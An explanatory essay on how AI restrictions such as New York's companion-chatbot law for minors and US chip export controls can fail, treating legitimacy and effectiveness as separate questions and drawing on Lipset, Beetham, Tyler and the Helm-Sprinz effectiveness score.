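# Legitimacy and Effectiveness: Two Separate Ways AI Restrictions Can Fail

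## AI restrictions and the two questions to ask of them

An AI restriction is a rule that forbids, limits or delays making, selling, sharing or using artificial intelligence, or the equipment and know-how behind it. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed one on October 28, 2026. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots (programs built for ongoing, personal conversation) for users under 18. According to ABC News (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, a chatbot may not pretend to a child that it is a real person with emotions, flatter the child, send sexually explicit messages or encourage secrecy. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets the state attorney general sue developers who break it. Penalties range from damages to shutting the chatbot down.

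Two questions to ask of this law are whether the people it governs accept it and whether it reduces the harm that children come to through chatbots, as it was meant to. The first question is about legitimacy, the belief among those a rule governs or affects that it is rightfully made and applied. The second is about effectiveness, which is how much a rule changes the outcome it was meant to change, compared with what would have happened without it.

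The two questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one. The New York bill passed the state Assembly unanimously, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Yet the Business Council of New York State had argued in May that it would "effectively ban minors" from tools they increasingly need. A unanimous vote is good evidence of what legislators think, but much weaker evidence of the views of companies that must redesign their products or teenagers who will lose a companion. Neither the vote nor the Business Council's memo is evidence of whether fewer children will come to harm. That depends on how many children the age checks catch, what a fifteen-year-old turns to once the familiar chatbot becomes stiff and formal, and whether developers can tell what the law forbids. Several of its categories are broadly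 worded or undefined, as Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press in the story that ABC News carried.

### Models, weights and chips

An AI model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from examples (text, images, computer code) instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. Its weights, also known as parameters, store what it learned. They are a list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which training adjusts little by little until the output is good. In practice, the weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies. Many companies therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and let customers send requests, while the developers of open-weight models publish the file.

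An advanced AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at the same time, which is most of what training and running a model involves. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and data centres house thousands of them. A chip, unlike a file, is a physical object that a customs officer can stop at a border. But a customer on another continent can rent time on a chip over the internet, which has caused regulators considerable difficulty.

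### Whom the rules bind

Some restrictions fall on developers. Besides its chatbot ban, New York has a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), from January 2027 these companies must have safety plans and alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours, and will be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable. Such rules are borderline cases under the definition, because they set conditions on building AI rather than forbid it. In September 2026 California adopted a similar law for chatbots, which requires developers to assess a model's risk to children and submit to an independent audit. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and border control. These were due to take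 effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Export controls are national rules that require permission to send listed goods, software or know-how to foreign places or persons. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, has tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent remote access to them, as McQue (2026) explains in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close that route. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide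 from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

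AI restrictions seldom target ordinary users directly. The EU's ban on "nudification" comes closest. The European Commission announced it in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and it began to apply on December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording, which prohibits "the use" of such a system as well as its sale, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The main burden still falls on businesses, because the Act generally exempts purely personal use from the duties it places on users.

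More often, users feel a restriction indirectly, when an app disappears, a company limits a new model to approved customers, or a website asks for proof of age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the New York chatbot law requires providers to offer several ways of checking a user's age. An adult who wants the full version of a companion chatbot will presumably have to pass such a check too, although the law's prohibitions protect only minors and its penalties fall on companies. Export controls work similarly. The seller and the data-centre operator have the legal duty, while the firm that goes without chips is abroad and has no say in the rules. So we have to ask both those who must obey a rule and those who live with its results whether they accept it, and their answers may well differ.

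### Lipset's four cells

The distinction between legitimacy and effectiveness comes from the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who drew it in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, his 1959 essay on the social conditions that keep a democracy stable. Much of the essay is about wealth and education, but Lipset also wanted to explain why some democracies survived the depression of the 1930s and others did not. Germany's democracy was the most prominent failure, even though the country was industrial and well educated.

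Lipset defined legitimacy as the degree to which people value institutions for themselves and consider them "right and proper". He used effectiveness to mean performance. Booth and Seligson (2012), in *Countries in the Study*, quote the definition of effectiveness from his later book *Political Man*, which says a government is effective to the extent that most citizens, and the groups with power, think it does the basic work of governing. A group can reject a government that performs well. In Lipset's account, important parts of the German army, civil service and aristocracy turned against the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, because its symbols and values negated their own, not because of its performance.

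Crossing the two gives four cells, here with examples from the essay:

| | Effective | Not effective |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | A: the United States, Sweden, Britain | B: democracies that stayed legitimate through the breakdown of the 1930s |
| **Not legitimate** | C: Germany and Austria in the late 1920s | D: Hungary and East Germany in the 1950s, which force held together |

Lipset was mostly interested in movement between the cells. When governments stopped coping in the 1930s, countries that moved from A to B remained democratic, while democracy broke down in those that moved from C to D. Before the slump, the difference between A and C was easy to miss because both kinds of government were working reasonably well. Legitimacy, in this account, helps a country get through bad years. Lipset therefore judged a well-governed but illegitimate colony to be less stable in the short run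 than a less effective government that people considered legitimate.

These cases illustrate the idea more than they test it. Lipset did propose a test of legitimacy that does not depend on later events, which is whether a country has a common "secular political culture", with rituals, holidays and heroes that all sides share. The United States passes this test, while France fails it because left and right honoured different heroes. But Lipset names only these two countries in setting out the test, and the essay also relies on hindsight for France. French democracy narrowly survived the 1930s, and Lipset took the large-scale French support for a collaborationist regime after the defeat of 1940 as conclusive proof that its legitimacy had been low, but such proof is available only after the crisis. A single rule has no holidays or heroes, so anyone who applies the table to rules needs another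 way to find out what people think of a rule before it gets into difficulty.

### The same table for a single rule

Lipset's cells hold whole political systems. With single restrictions in them, the table looks like this:

| | Moves its intended outcome | Does not move it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | The rule stays and does its job | The rule stays, few people complain, and the problem goes on |
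| **Rejected** | The rule works for as long as authorities can keep it in force | The rule has neither results nor supporters to protect it |

Each cell describes a rule's condition, and a rule can stay in a bad cell for years without failing. A legitimacy failure happens when a restriction is repealed, left unenforced or widely defied because people reject it as wrongful. An effectiveness failure happens when a restriction stays in force but does not achieve a worthwhile part of its intended outcome. The top right cell is probably the easiest to overlook, since people have little reason to check on a rule that offends nobody.

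Rules differ from governments in several ways. One is that the stakes are lower. In Lipset's bottom row a crisis could end democracy itself, but a government can survive the rejection of one rule almost unharmed. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that also covered some model weights. Industry, US partners and allies protested. By May the bureau, under a new president, had announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the control on weights. The bureau continued to operate, and it extended its controls on chips in the same document.

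This was less clearly a legitimacy failure in the strict sense. Morrison Foerster describe protests over the rule's impact, but the protesters may have objected more to its cost than to the government's right to impose it, and the new administration might have dropped its predecessor's scheme anyway. Whether the rule would have been effective is also unknown, because the bureau never enforced it.

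Conversely, people may obey a rule they think foolish because they trust the legislature that passed it. A single restriction can therefore rely for a while on the legislature's legitimacy, whereas the political systems Lipset studied had no other institution's legitimacy to rely on.

Effectiveness also needs a different meaning when applied to a single restriction. Lipset's definition depends on opinion, since it counts a government as effective if it performs as most people and powerful groups expect. By that standard, a chatbot law that satisfied every parent in New York would be a success even if the number of harmed children stayed the same. A restriction must instead be compared with what would have happened without it. This makes the two questions more separate than they were in 1959, but it also makes effectiveness harder to assess, because nobody can observe New York without its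 law.

Judging a restriction's legitimacy also requires deciding whose opinion counts. Lipset could speak of "the population" because a political system has one, but an export control affects American chip designers, Malaysian data-centre operators and Chinese AI companies, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

### Why it matters which failure is happening

If many people evade a restriction because evasion is easy and nobody is checking, stricter enforcement, with more checks and heavier penalties, may well work. But if they evade it because they think the rule is wrongful, stricter enforcement can deepen the resentment that caused the evasion.

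Lipset describes a spiral of this kind on a much larger scale. German workers turned to extremist ideologies where the authorities used force to keep them out of politics, and these ideologies convinced the established classes that the workers' movement was not a legitimate alternative. In southern Germany, where workers gained full citizenship rights in the late 19th century, reformist socialism prevailed. Being shut out of politics is far worse than losing access to a chatbot, so the parallel illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how strong it would be in the case of AI.

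Lawmakers usually try to make a rule more acceptable by narrowing it, adding exemptions or delaying its start, but each of these changes makes it less effective. The European Commission presented the changes that delayed the Act's high-risk duties as a way to simplify compliance and help European businesses compete. Even if the delay improves the Act's standing with those businesses, the duties will protect nobody until they take effect. The New York chatbot law makes a similar but smaller trade-off. LaCasse reports that providers must offer at least one age check that does not rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. This should make the checks more acceptable to adults, but it may also make them easier for a determined teenager to pass.

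Preventing diversion can also enlarge the group whose acceptance of a restriction matters. The November chip rule added five countries because chips were at risk of being diverted through them to China. It applies even to buyers in those countries who never resold chips, but it exempts qualifying customers with American headquarters, subject to reporting. A Brazilian company may therefore have to wait for a US licence to receive chips that an American-owned rival in the same city can get without one.

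## What it means for people to accept a restriction

Lipset's idea of legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. For Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe that its rulers have a right to command them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced this belief to tradition, faith in a particular leader, or trust in the legality of the system. He thought it worth studying because an order that people believe in is more stable than one they follow out of self-interest or habit.

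Philosophers usually ask whether power deserves acceptance, which is the question of normative legitimacy. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay that tries to reconnect the two traditions, opens by asking both why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. A population can accept a censorship law that it ought to reject, or reject a safety rule that deserves its support. Some philosophers, including John Rawls, treat normative legitimacy as a lower standard than justice, so that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. But people act on what they believe, so a prediction about whether they will put up with a rule has to start from their beliefs, rather than from a proof that the rule deserves acceptance.

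The political theorist David Beetham argues in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that power is legitimate to the extent that it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not they have compared the two yet. He thought Weber's influence on the subject had been "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy were only belief, Beetham argues, rulers could get it through good publicity, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. A social scientist who merely recorded belief would also be surprised each time people took to the streets. Beetham gives the example of British elections, where voters went on believing that a parliament should represent them while the voting system gave results further and further from the votes they had cast. In his view, the system was losing legitimacy before people publicly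 acknowledged it.

He split legitimacy into three levels. Power must follow established rules, those rules must be justified by beliefs that the powerful and their subordinates share, and the subordinates must show consent through some action, such as voting or signing a contract. A restriction can do well on one level and badly on another. The November 2026 chip rule, for example, may be valid under US law, but a Malaysian data-centre operator may not share the belief that keeping chips from Chinese companies serves a common interest.

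Weber's and Beetham's accounts fit together fairly well for a single rule. People defy or tolerate a rule because of what they think of it, so its legitimacy fails only if they really disbelieve in it, as Weber's definition implies. The gap Beetham describes, between what a rule does and what people think such rules are for, is a reason to expect disbelief later, an early sign that Lipset's table did not include.

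### Good performance and the right to decide

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) applies this sociology to AI. Abiri argues that AI systems already govern people by ranking speech, filtering job applicants and sorting claims. Engineers work on alignment, which means making a system pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected accept that somebody had the right to set those objectives. Because "performance doesn't guarantee recognition", as Abiri writes, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a political crisis.

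Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public came to ask why a handful of firms should make the rules for speech. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded with an Oversight Board that issues reasoned opinions like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can justify how a company moderates content, but not its power to do so. The case is suggestive, but some of the backlash may have been about results rather than legitimacy, since many critics also thought the platforms performed badly, for instance by spreading abuse and falsehoods.

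Abiri writes about the power AI exercises over people, but the argument also applies to restrictions, which are power over AI. Suppose a company offers its strongest model only to a few approved customers, and this prevents every attack it was meant to prevent. A researcher the company turned away can still ask who gave it the right to choose. Good results may eventually persuade the researcher to accept the restriction, but this isn't guaranteed.

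### Four things that look like acceptance

People can dislike a restriction and still see it as legitimate, though popularity is the most common stand-in for legitimacy. Imagine a developer in Albany who thinks New York's chatbot law is clumsy and expects teenagers to get around the age checks she is paying for. She would have voted against the law, but she obeys it because she thinks an elected legislature is entitled to pass it. Bowers and Robinson's *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* gives these two attitudes different names in criminal law. A justice system has legitimacy when people see its enforcement and trials as fair, and moral credibility when its punishments match their sense of who deserves what.

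When people feel strongly about an issue, it is harder to separate whether they see a decision as legitimate from whether they agree with it. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, describe an earlier survey experiment in which Americans imagined the Supreme Court upholding or overturning legal abortion. Letting people express their views made the Court seem more legitimate only to participants without strong moral convictions about abortion. The others judged its legitimacy mainly by whether they agreed with the ruling. Most developers probably don't have strong moral convictions about age checks. That might not be true of a ban on publishing model weights, since some programmers regard open publication as a moral principle.

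Legality is easier to confuse with legitimacy because legality helps produce legitimacy. Abiri cites a survey in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legality made policies seem more legitimate to respondents even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for online censorship, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri calls these outward forms of law, such as published and stable rules, "thin" legality. With "thick" legality, a political community can also see the rules as its own work. The Brazilian company that must wait for a US licence gets only the thin kind. It can accept that the chip rule is valid American law and still deny that the US government has the right to decide what it buys.

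Compliance out of fear looks the same from outside as compliance out of conviction. One firm may keep its image generator away from "nudification" because it thinks the EU's ban is right, and another because it cannot afford the fine. They will behave alike until enforcement weakens. A harder case is a data-centre operator that signs US licence conditions because it has no other way to get the chips. Weber would find no belief in the rule's legitimacy here. For Beetham the signature still counts, because consent creates a commitment whatever the motive, and the powerful can show it to third parties. Beetham may be right about obligation, but because the operator signed mainly to get chips, the signature is very weak evidence of what it thinks of the rule.

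Trust in the current government is an attitude to the people in office, and it is separate from the belief that a law is rightful. A New Yorker who has never voted for Hochul, and who expects her administration to bungle the enforcement, can still think the chatbot law rightful because the Assembly passed it unanimously. A president's loyal supporter may think that a worldwide licensing scheme needed a vote in Congress. Researchers often mix the two attitudes. Alam and Rai, for example, measured a police department's legitimacy by averaging answers to three questions, one of which asked how much people trusted it. A finding about legitimacy may therefore be largely a finding about trust. Scholars also disagree about whether a felt obligation to obey is part of legitimacy.

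### Whose acceptance counts

Beetham observed that the powerful need the consent of at least their most significant subordinates, but not necessarily of everyone. For an AI restriction, a group's significance depends on how it can affect the restriction.

The general public can vote out the lawmakers, but most people never come across a rule on chip exports and may have no opinion of it. The users who bear the burden are fewer, care more, and can look for ways around the rule. Some of them, such as the teenagers whom New York's law protects, cannot vote on it. A poll of the whole population may hide these users' views. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes similarly that oppressed minorities often see institutions as illegitimate, and rightly, because the social order is unjust to them.

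Regulated firms have to carry out the rule, and can do so generously or grudgingly. Officials are few but have great influence. New York's chatbot law relies on the state attorney general to sue, so one official who thought the law wrongful could damage it more by declining to sue than many thousands of annoyed users could. Allied governments matter most for export controls. The United States cannot watch every warehouse in Malaysia or Brazil, and an allied government that resents a control can be slow to investigate resold chips.

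Firms are usually the most vocal of these groups, so people easily mistake a lobbying campaign for public rejection. The size of a campaign mainly reflects how much money is at stake and how well the industry is organised. Firms often object to the cost of a restriction rather than to the state's right to impose it. A firm that asks legislators to amend a bill also treats them as the proper people to decide, which is closer to Beetham's evidence of consent than to defiance. If the Business Council had stopped New York's chatbot law, the bill would have failed without the public having rejected it.

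Lobbyists sometimes report what customers really think, or persuade customers to think it. The evidence for this is what the customers themselves say and do. Firms can also reject a rule because they themselves consider it wrongful. If many firms openly refused to follow the rule, that would be a legitimacy failure even if the public approved of it.

### Tyler's argument

Why would the developer in Albany obey a law that she dislikes and could probably get away with breaking? The American psychologist Tom Tyler gave the best-known answer in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of the book, sets out the argument, which has three premises:

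1. People obey the law mainly because they think they should, and less because they fear punishment. Two beliefs dominate: that the forbidden act is wrong, and that the authority forbidding it is legitimate.
2. People see an authority as legitimate largely because it follows fair procedures.
3. People judge whether a procedure is fair mainly by things other than the outcome, such as whether they had a chance to speak.

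An authority that treats people fairly can therefore expect them to comply voluntarily, even when it rules against them. This is attractive to lawmakers because procedures are much easier to change than people's morals.

Tyler's evidence came from a panel study, which questions the same people more than once. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents for about 25 minutes each. A year later they interviewed a random subset of 804 again. To study the effect of encounters with the law, Tyler used only people who had dealt with the police or courts in a matter where they had something at stake, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Interviewing people twice lets a researcher compare their views before and after an encounter with the police that nobody could ethically arrange as an experiment.

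Hamilton admired the data but warned that Tyler's statistical models were theories about the data, and that other models might fit equally well. The panel results rested on the smallest samples and most needed replication. She also doubted that the argument held everywhere, because revolutionary leaders talk about who gets what and seldom about procedure, and people who are short of food may not be content with the freedom to complain about it.

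### The dispute over cause

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made a more basic objection in an exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (Volume 13). They agreed that people who feel the police treat them fairly tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law. But they found no good evidence that changing how the police behave changes whether people see them as legitimate or obey the law.

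*Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith, 2020) describes two other possible explanations. One is a common cause. Someone who grew up in a segregated neighbourhood with a history of police discrimination may think the police both unfair and illegitimate before ever speaking to an officer. The other is reverse causation, where people who already respect the police remember being treated well. Tyler himself found in the 1980s that people's earlier views of the authorities affected how they judged their treatment.

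In his reply, Tyler conceded that there was little such research on policing, but he considered the large literatures in social psychology and management, including experiments in workplaces and courtrooms, enough to justify reform. He also thought it unrealistic to expect one encounter to change views formed over a lifetime. Nagin and Telep answered that the two sides now agreed about the evidence and differed over how frankly to tell policy makers that it was weak. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) then made Tyler's point about lifelong views central to their own argument. If family, community and history shape how people see the police, politer treatment during a traffic stop should not be expected to change their views much.

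The strongest later test took place in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, chose 40 high-crime streets in each city and randomly assigned half to officers with 40 hours of training in fair procedure. Observers rode along without knowing which officers had been trained. The trained officers listened more, showed more respect and made over 60% fewer arrests. Over the nine months of the experiment, recorded crime incidents were 14% lower on their streets than on the comparison streets, although calls from the public about crime showed no clear difference. Residents of their streets were also less likely to say that the police harassed people. Yet the training had no detectable effect on how legitimate residents thought the police were.

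So fairer conduct may have reduced crime, but apparently not through legitimacy, the middle link in Tyler's chain. Weisburd and colleagues offer one possible explanation consistent with the theory. Untrained officers continued to answer emergency calls on the same streets, and the trained officers supplied only about half to three-fifths of the police time there.

Studies that follow people over time also cast doubt on the second premise. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith used seven rounds of interviews with 1,354 young offenders and found that a person's view of police fairness rarely predicted their later view of police legitimacy. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025), a study of 617 people, mostly from high-crime areas of Baltimore, found little sign that perceived fairness led to a felt obligation to obey, and some sign of the reverse.

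Experiments with written scenarios give Tyler more support, but only for part of the chain. In *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop. Better treatment was associated with higher legitimacy but made no clear difference to whether people said they would comply. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) repeated the experiment with Dutch respondents, who often said they would comply because that is what one does, however the officer behaved.

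Alam and Rai's five experiments suggest that Tyler underrated how much the content of rules matters. In one of them, 528 people read about a man whom the police had fined $1,000 and given 100 hours of community service for protesting in a park with a megaphone. Half read that he was protesting against government corruption, and half that he was protesting against laws banning animal cruelty. The first group rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15 and the second at 4.50, and the first group was also less willing to obey the police in future. A later experiment also varied the fairness of the procedure, and only moral agreement with the punished act predicted willingness to obey. These are stated intentions about an imaginary police force, so the size of the effect in real life is unknown.

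Almost all of this research concerns the police, but few people will ever meet an official of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Writing about the Supreme Court in 1991, the political scientist James Gibson argued that citizens who do not know how an institution works can hardly judge its procedures, and probably rely on their general attitude to it instead. A careful public consultation on an AI rule may therefore impress the firms that take part but go unnoticed by everyone else.

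On the other hand, the standing of the lawmaker may matter more for AI than for ordinary crime. Nagin and Telep doubt that fair policing will reduce robbery or assault, partly because the laws against them have lasting legitimacy of their own. A new AI restriction has no such history. In *Obeying the Law in America*, a summary of his work, Tyler notes that parts of the American public see nothing morally wrong in copying software illegally. Running a forbidden model on one's own computer would probably feel much more like copying software than like burglary, and people who feel no guilt about an act are held back only by respect for the lawmaker or fear of punishment.

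### From rejection to failure

A restriction that people think wrongful fails only when somebody acts on that belief.

Repeal is the most visible route. Support for legalising marijuana in the United States rose from 25% in 1995 to 60% in 2016, according to another article in the same volume of the Annual Review. Between 2012 and 2016, voters in eight states with a fifth of the country's population passed ballot measures allowing its sale for non-medical use. The figures do not show how many of these voters thought the ban wrongful and how many thought it useless or wanted the tax revenue. Only the votes of those who thought it wrongful are evidence of a legitimacy failure.

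Officials can also refuse to enforce a rule that is still law. Federal law still banned marijuana, but the federal government let states and cities tax the trade. According to the article, this tolerance, which the government had already shown toward medical marijuana, made further legalisation easier. Refusal is harder to detect than repeal. If New York's attorney general brings no cases under the chatbot law, she may object to it, or she may lack staff or have found no breaches.

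Open defiance means breaking a rule without hiding it, usually while giving a reason. A smuggler who relabels a crate of chips probably wants money and doesn't object to export controls in principle. A programmer who publishes forbidden model weights under her own name, with an essay on why the ban is wrong, is rejecting the rule. Most rules still work when a few people openly defy them. A ban on publishing weights may not, because one upload makes the file available to everyone who wants it, including people who would never have been the first to break the rule. A tiny minority could therefore defeat a restriction that most people accept.

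Opponents can also challenge a rule in court. The court decides whether the rule is legally valid, which is Beetham's first level, and mostly doesn't consider what people believe about it. A company with no objection in principle can win a suit it brought to save money, and a challenge can fail even when the public thinks the rule is outrageous. A successful challenge is therefore a legitimacy failure only if the challengers sued because they thought the rule was wrongful. An unsuccessful challenge may even increase acceptance of the rule, since in Abiri's account people are more willing to accept a decision once they have had a credible chance to contest it.

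## What it means for a restriction to work

A restriction can survive every lawsuit and keep the support of everyone it governs without reducing the harm that led lawmakers to pass it. To find out whether it reduces that harm, regulators need to be clear about what they are counting. They can count the authorities' own activity, such as refusing licences or imposing fines; behaviour, chiefly whether people and firms comply; or outcomes, such as how many children come to harm. Activity is the easiest to count because regulators already have the figures.

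A restriction can do well on activity and behaviour without changing the outcome. Suppose that in early 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had refused every application to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, and that every seller had obeyed. If Chinese companies had then rented as much computing power abroad as they would otherwise have bought, the control would have achieved nothing.

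Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, issued guidance and wrote to the companies. It also surveyed families just before the law took effect and again about three months later. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, offline activities or problematic internet use.

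The fall in accounts also overstates how much behaviour changed. According to eSafety, the share of children who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The regulator thinks it is too early to judge whether the law has achieved its aims, which is reasonable after three months. The figures also do not show how many platforms broke the law, because the law requires platforms to take reasonable steps, and these can still miss some children. But half of the children who kept accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, which is some reason to suspect that the platforms could have done more.

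### What would have happened anyway

A rule works if the outcome is better than it would have been without the rule (the counterfactual), so even a clear improvement over time doesn't prove that the rule worked. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes advice from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that governments should use statistical controls to rule out "confounders", meaning other causes of the same change. In Australia, one possible confounder is the summer holidays, which fell between the two surveys. The children were also a few months older by the second survey. Older children are presumably more likely to have accounts, so the true effect on accounts may be slightly larger than the drop suggests.

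Researchers who study environmental treaties have gone furthest in turning this comparison into a number. The usual score comes from Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000). If we measure everything as an amount of harm, it is

E = (N − A) / (N − T)

where N is the outcome without the rule, A is the actual outcome and T is the target. The top of the fraction is the improvement that the rule caused, and the bottom is the improvement that it could have caused. (Helm and Sprinz write the formula in terms of reductions in pollution, which gives the same result.)

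A score of 0 means that the rule changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it reached its target. Helm and Sprinz keep their scores between these limits, but it makes sense to allow scores below 0 for AI restrictions, because a rule can make things worse. Suppose 100 teenagers a year would come to harm without a chatbot law, and the target is 60. If the law drives so many teenagers to worse chatbots abroad that 110 come to harm, the score is (100 − 110) / (100 − 60), or −0.25.

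Helm and Sprinz applied the score to European agreements on air pollution, which carries acid rain across borders. In the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, governments promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Emissions in Eastern Europe did fall a great deal, but Helm and Sprinz (1999) point out in an earlier version of the paper that the collapse of the region's economies might account for virtually all of the fall. To estimate what would have happened without the agreement, research teams in ten countries interviewed experts from government, environmental groups and universities. Helm and Sprinz averaged the answers with those of a specialist who covered all 25 countries. These are some of the results for sulphur:

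| | Expected change without the agreement | Actual change | Best joint outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 countries | −41% | −49% | −62% | 0.39 |
| Federal Republic of Germany | −54% | −58% | −67% | 0.33 |
| Portugal | +20% | +13% | +8% | 0.59 |
| Finland | −60% | −79% | −64% | 1 (capped) |

Germany cut its emissions by more than half, but it would have made most of the cut anyway. Portugal's emissions rose, but it scores higher because the experts expected them to rise even more. Ranking the two countries by actual changes alone would reverse their order.

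These scores are only as accurate as the experts' guesses. If emissions across the region would have fallen by 36% without the agreement, rather than 41%, the overall score rises to 0.50 (with the best joint outcome unchanged). If they would have fallen by 46%, it drops to 0.19. The political scientist Oran Young doubted that experts or databases could supply reliable figures. Replying in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal agreed that precise estimates are very hard to make, but argued that comparisons are safer. If an evaluator makes about the same error before and after a change in the rules, the scores will still show whether the change helped. Young answered in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003) that the basic problems with N and T remained unsolved.

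Young's doubts seem even more serious for AI restrictions, because the technology changes so quickly that experts may disagree widely about what would have happened without a rule. Reporting a range of scores, one for each plausible counterfactual, is more honest than reporting a single score to two decimal places. Ways to estimate the counterfactual from data rather than opinion appear later, with the methods for monitoring outcomes.

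### Who chooses the target

The region cut emissions by 49%, more than the 30% the Helsinki Protocol required. But the experts thought emissions would have fallen by 41% without any agreement. By that estimate, governments had promised a smaller cut than would have happened anyway. With such a target, the formula gives a meaningless result because N − T is negative.

People who write a rule and also set the standard for judging it can guarantee success by aiming low, so Helm and Sprinz did not use the treaty's own target. Instead, they calculated a "collective optimum". A country acting alone cuts pollution until the next cut would cost more than the damage it prevents at home. In the collective optimum, each country also counts the damage its pollution does to its neighbours, so most countries cut more. The optimum depends on how quickly damage grows as pollution rises. Helm and Sprinz assumed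 that it grows at an increasing rate, and the scores were substantially lower when they tried a constant rate instead.

Nobody has calculated anything like this for AI, so an evaluator usually has to start from officials' stated aims. Officials often have several aims, or describe them vaguely so that everyone can agree. A chip control might aim to keep chips out of weapons programmes, slow a rival country's AI industry, or both, and it could do well on one and badly on the other. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* lists children's mental health, exposure to online risks, digital habits and help-seeking, along with family relationships and platforms' compliance with the law.

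With so many aims, each side can pick the one that suits it after the results come in. Supporters of the Australian law can cite the fall in the share of children who think those without social media are missing out (from 43.3% to 36.3%), while opponents can cite the rise in parents who are unaware that their child has been using social media. Averaging the results into a single score would hide this disagreement, because someone has to decide how much each aim counts.

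It is better to score each aim separately and to set the targets before the data arrive. The Australian evaluators publicly registered the outcomes they would study, but listing outcomes does not set targets for them. Legislators are the natural choice to set targets because they decide what a law is for. If they leave the purpose vague, a regulator or researcher will end up making a political choice, and should at least make it openly.

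### Where the effect gets lost

A low score does not show why a rule achieved so little. For that it helps to break the reduction in harm into four parts:

share of harm removed = coverage × compliance × (1 − share replaced by substitutes) × share of the harm that depends on the restricted activity

Coverage is how much of the activity the rule applies to. Compliance is how much of the covered activity stops. People may switch to substitutes the rule does not cover, and the share replaced by substitutes is how much of the harm comes back as a result. Some of the harm may not come from the restricted activity, so restricting that activity cannot remove it.

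American air-quality planners use a similar calculation. They multiply how much a control device reduces emissions by how well the programme works in practice and by the share of emissions that comes from regulated facilities (National Emissions Collaborative, *Instructions for Providing Control Measure Information for State-Specific Rules*). The US Environmental Protection Agency long recommended a default of 80% for how well a programme works in practice. *Ozone Nonattainment Planning*, an agency memo (Shaver, 1995), traces this default to experience in the late 1980s, when many programmes delivered less than planned because of noncompliance, equipment breakdowns and flaws in the rules. States could use another figure if they had a study to support it.

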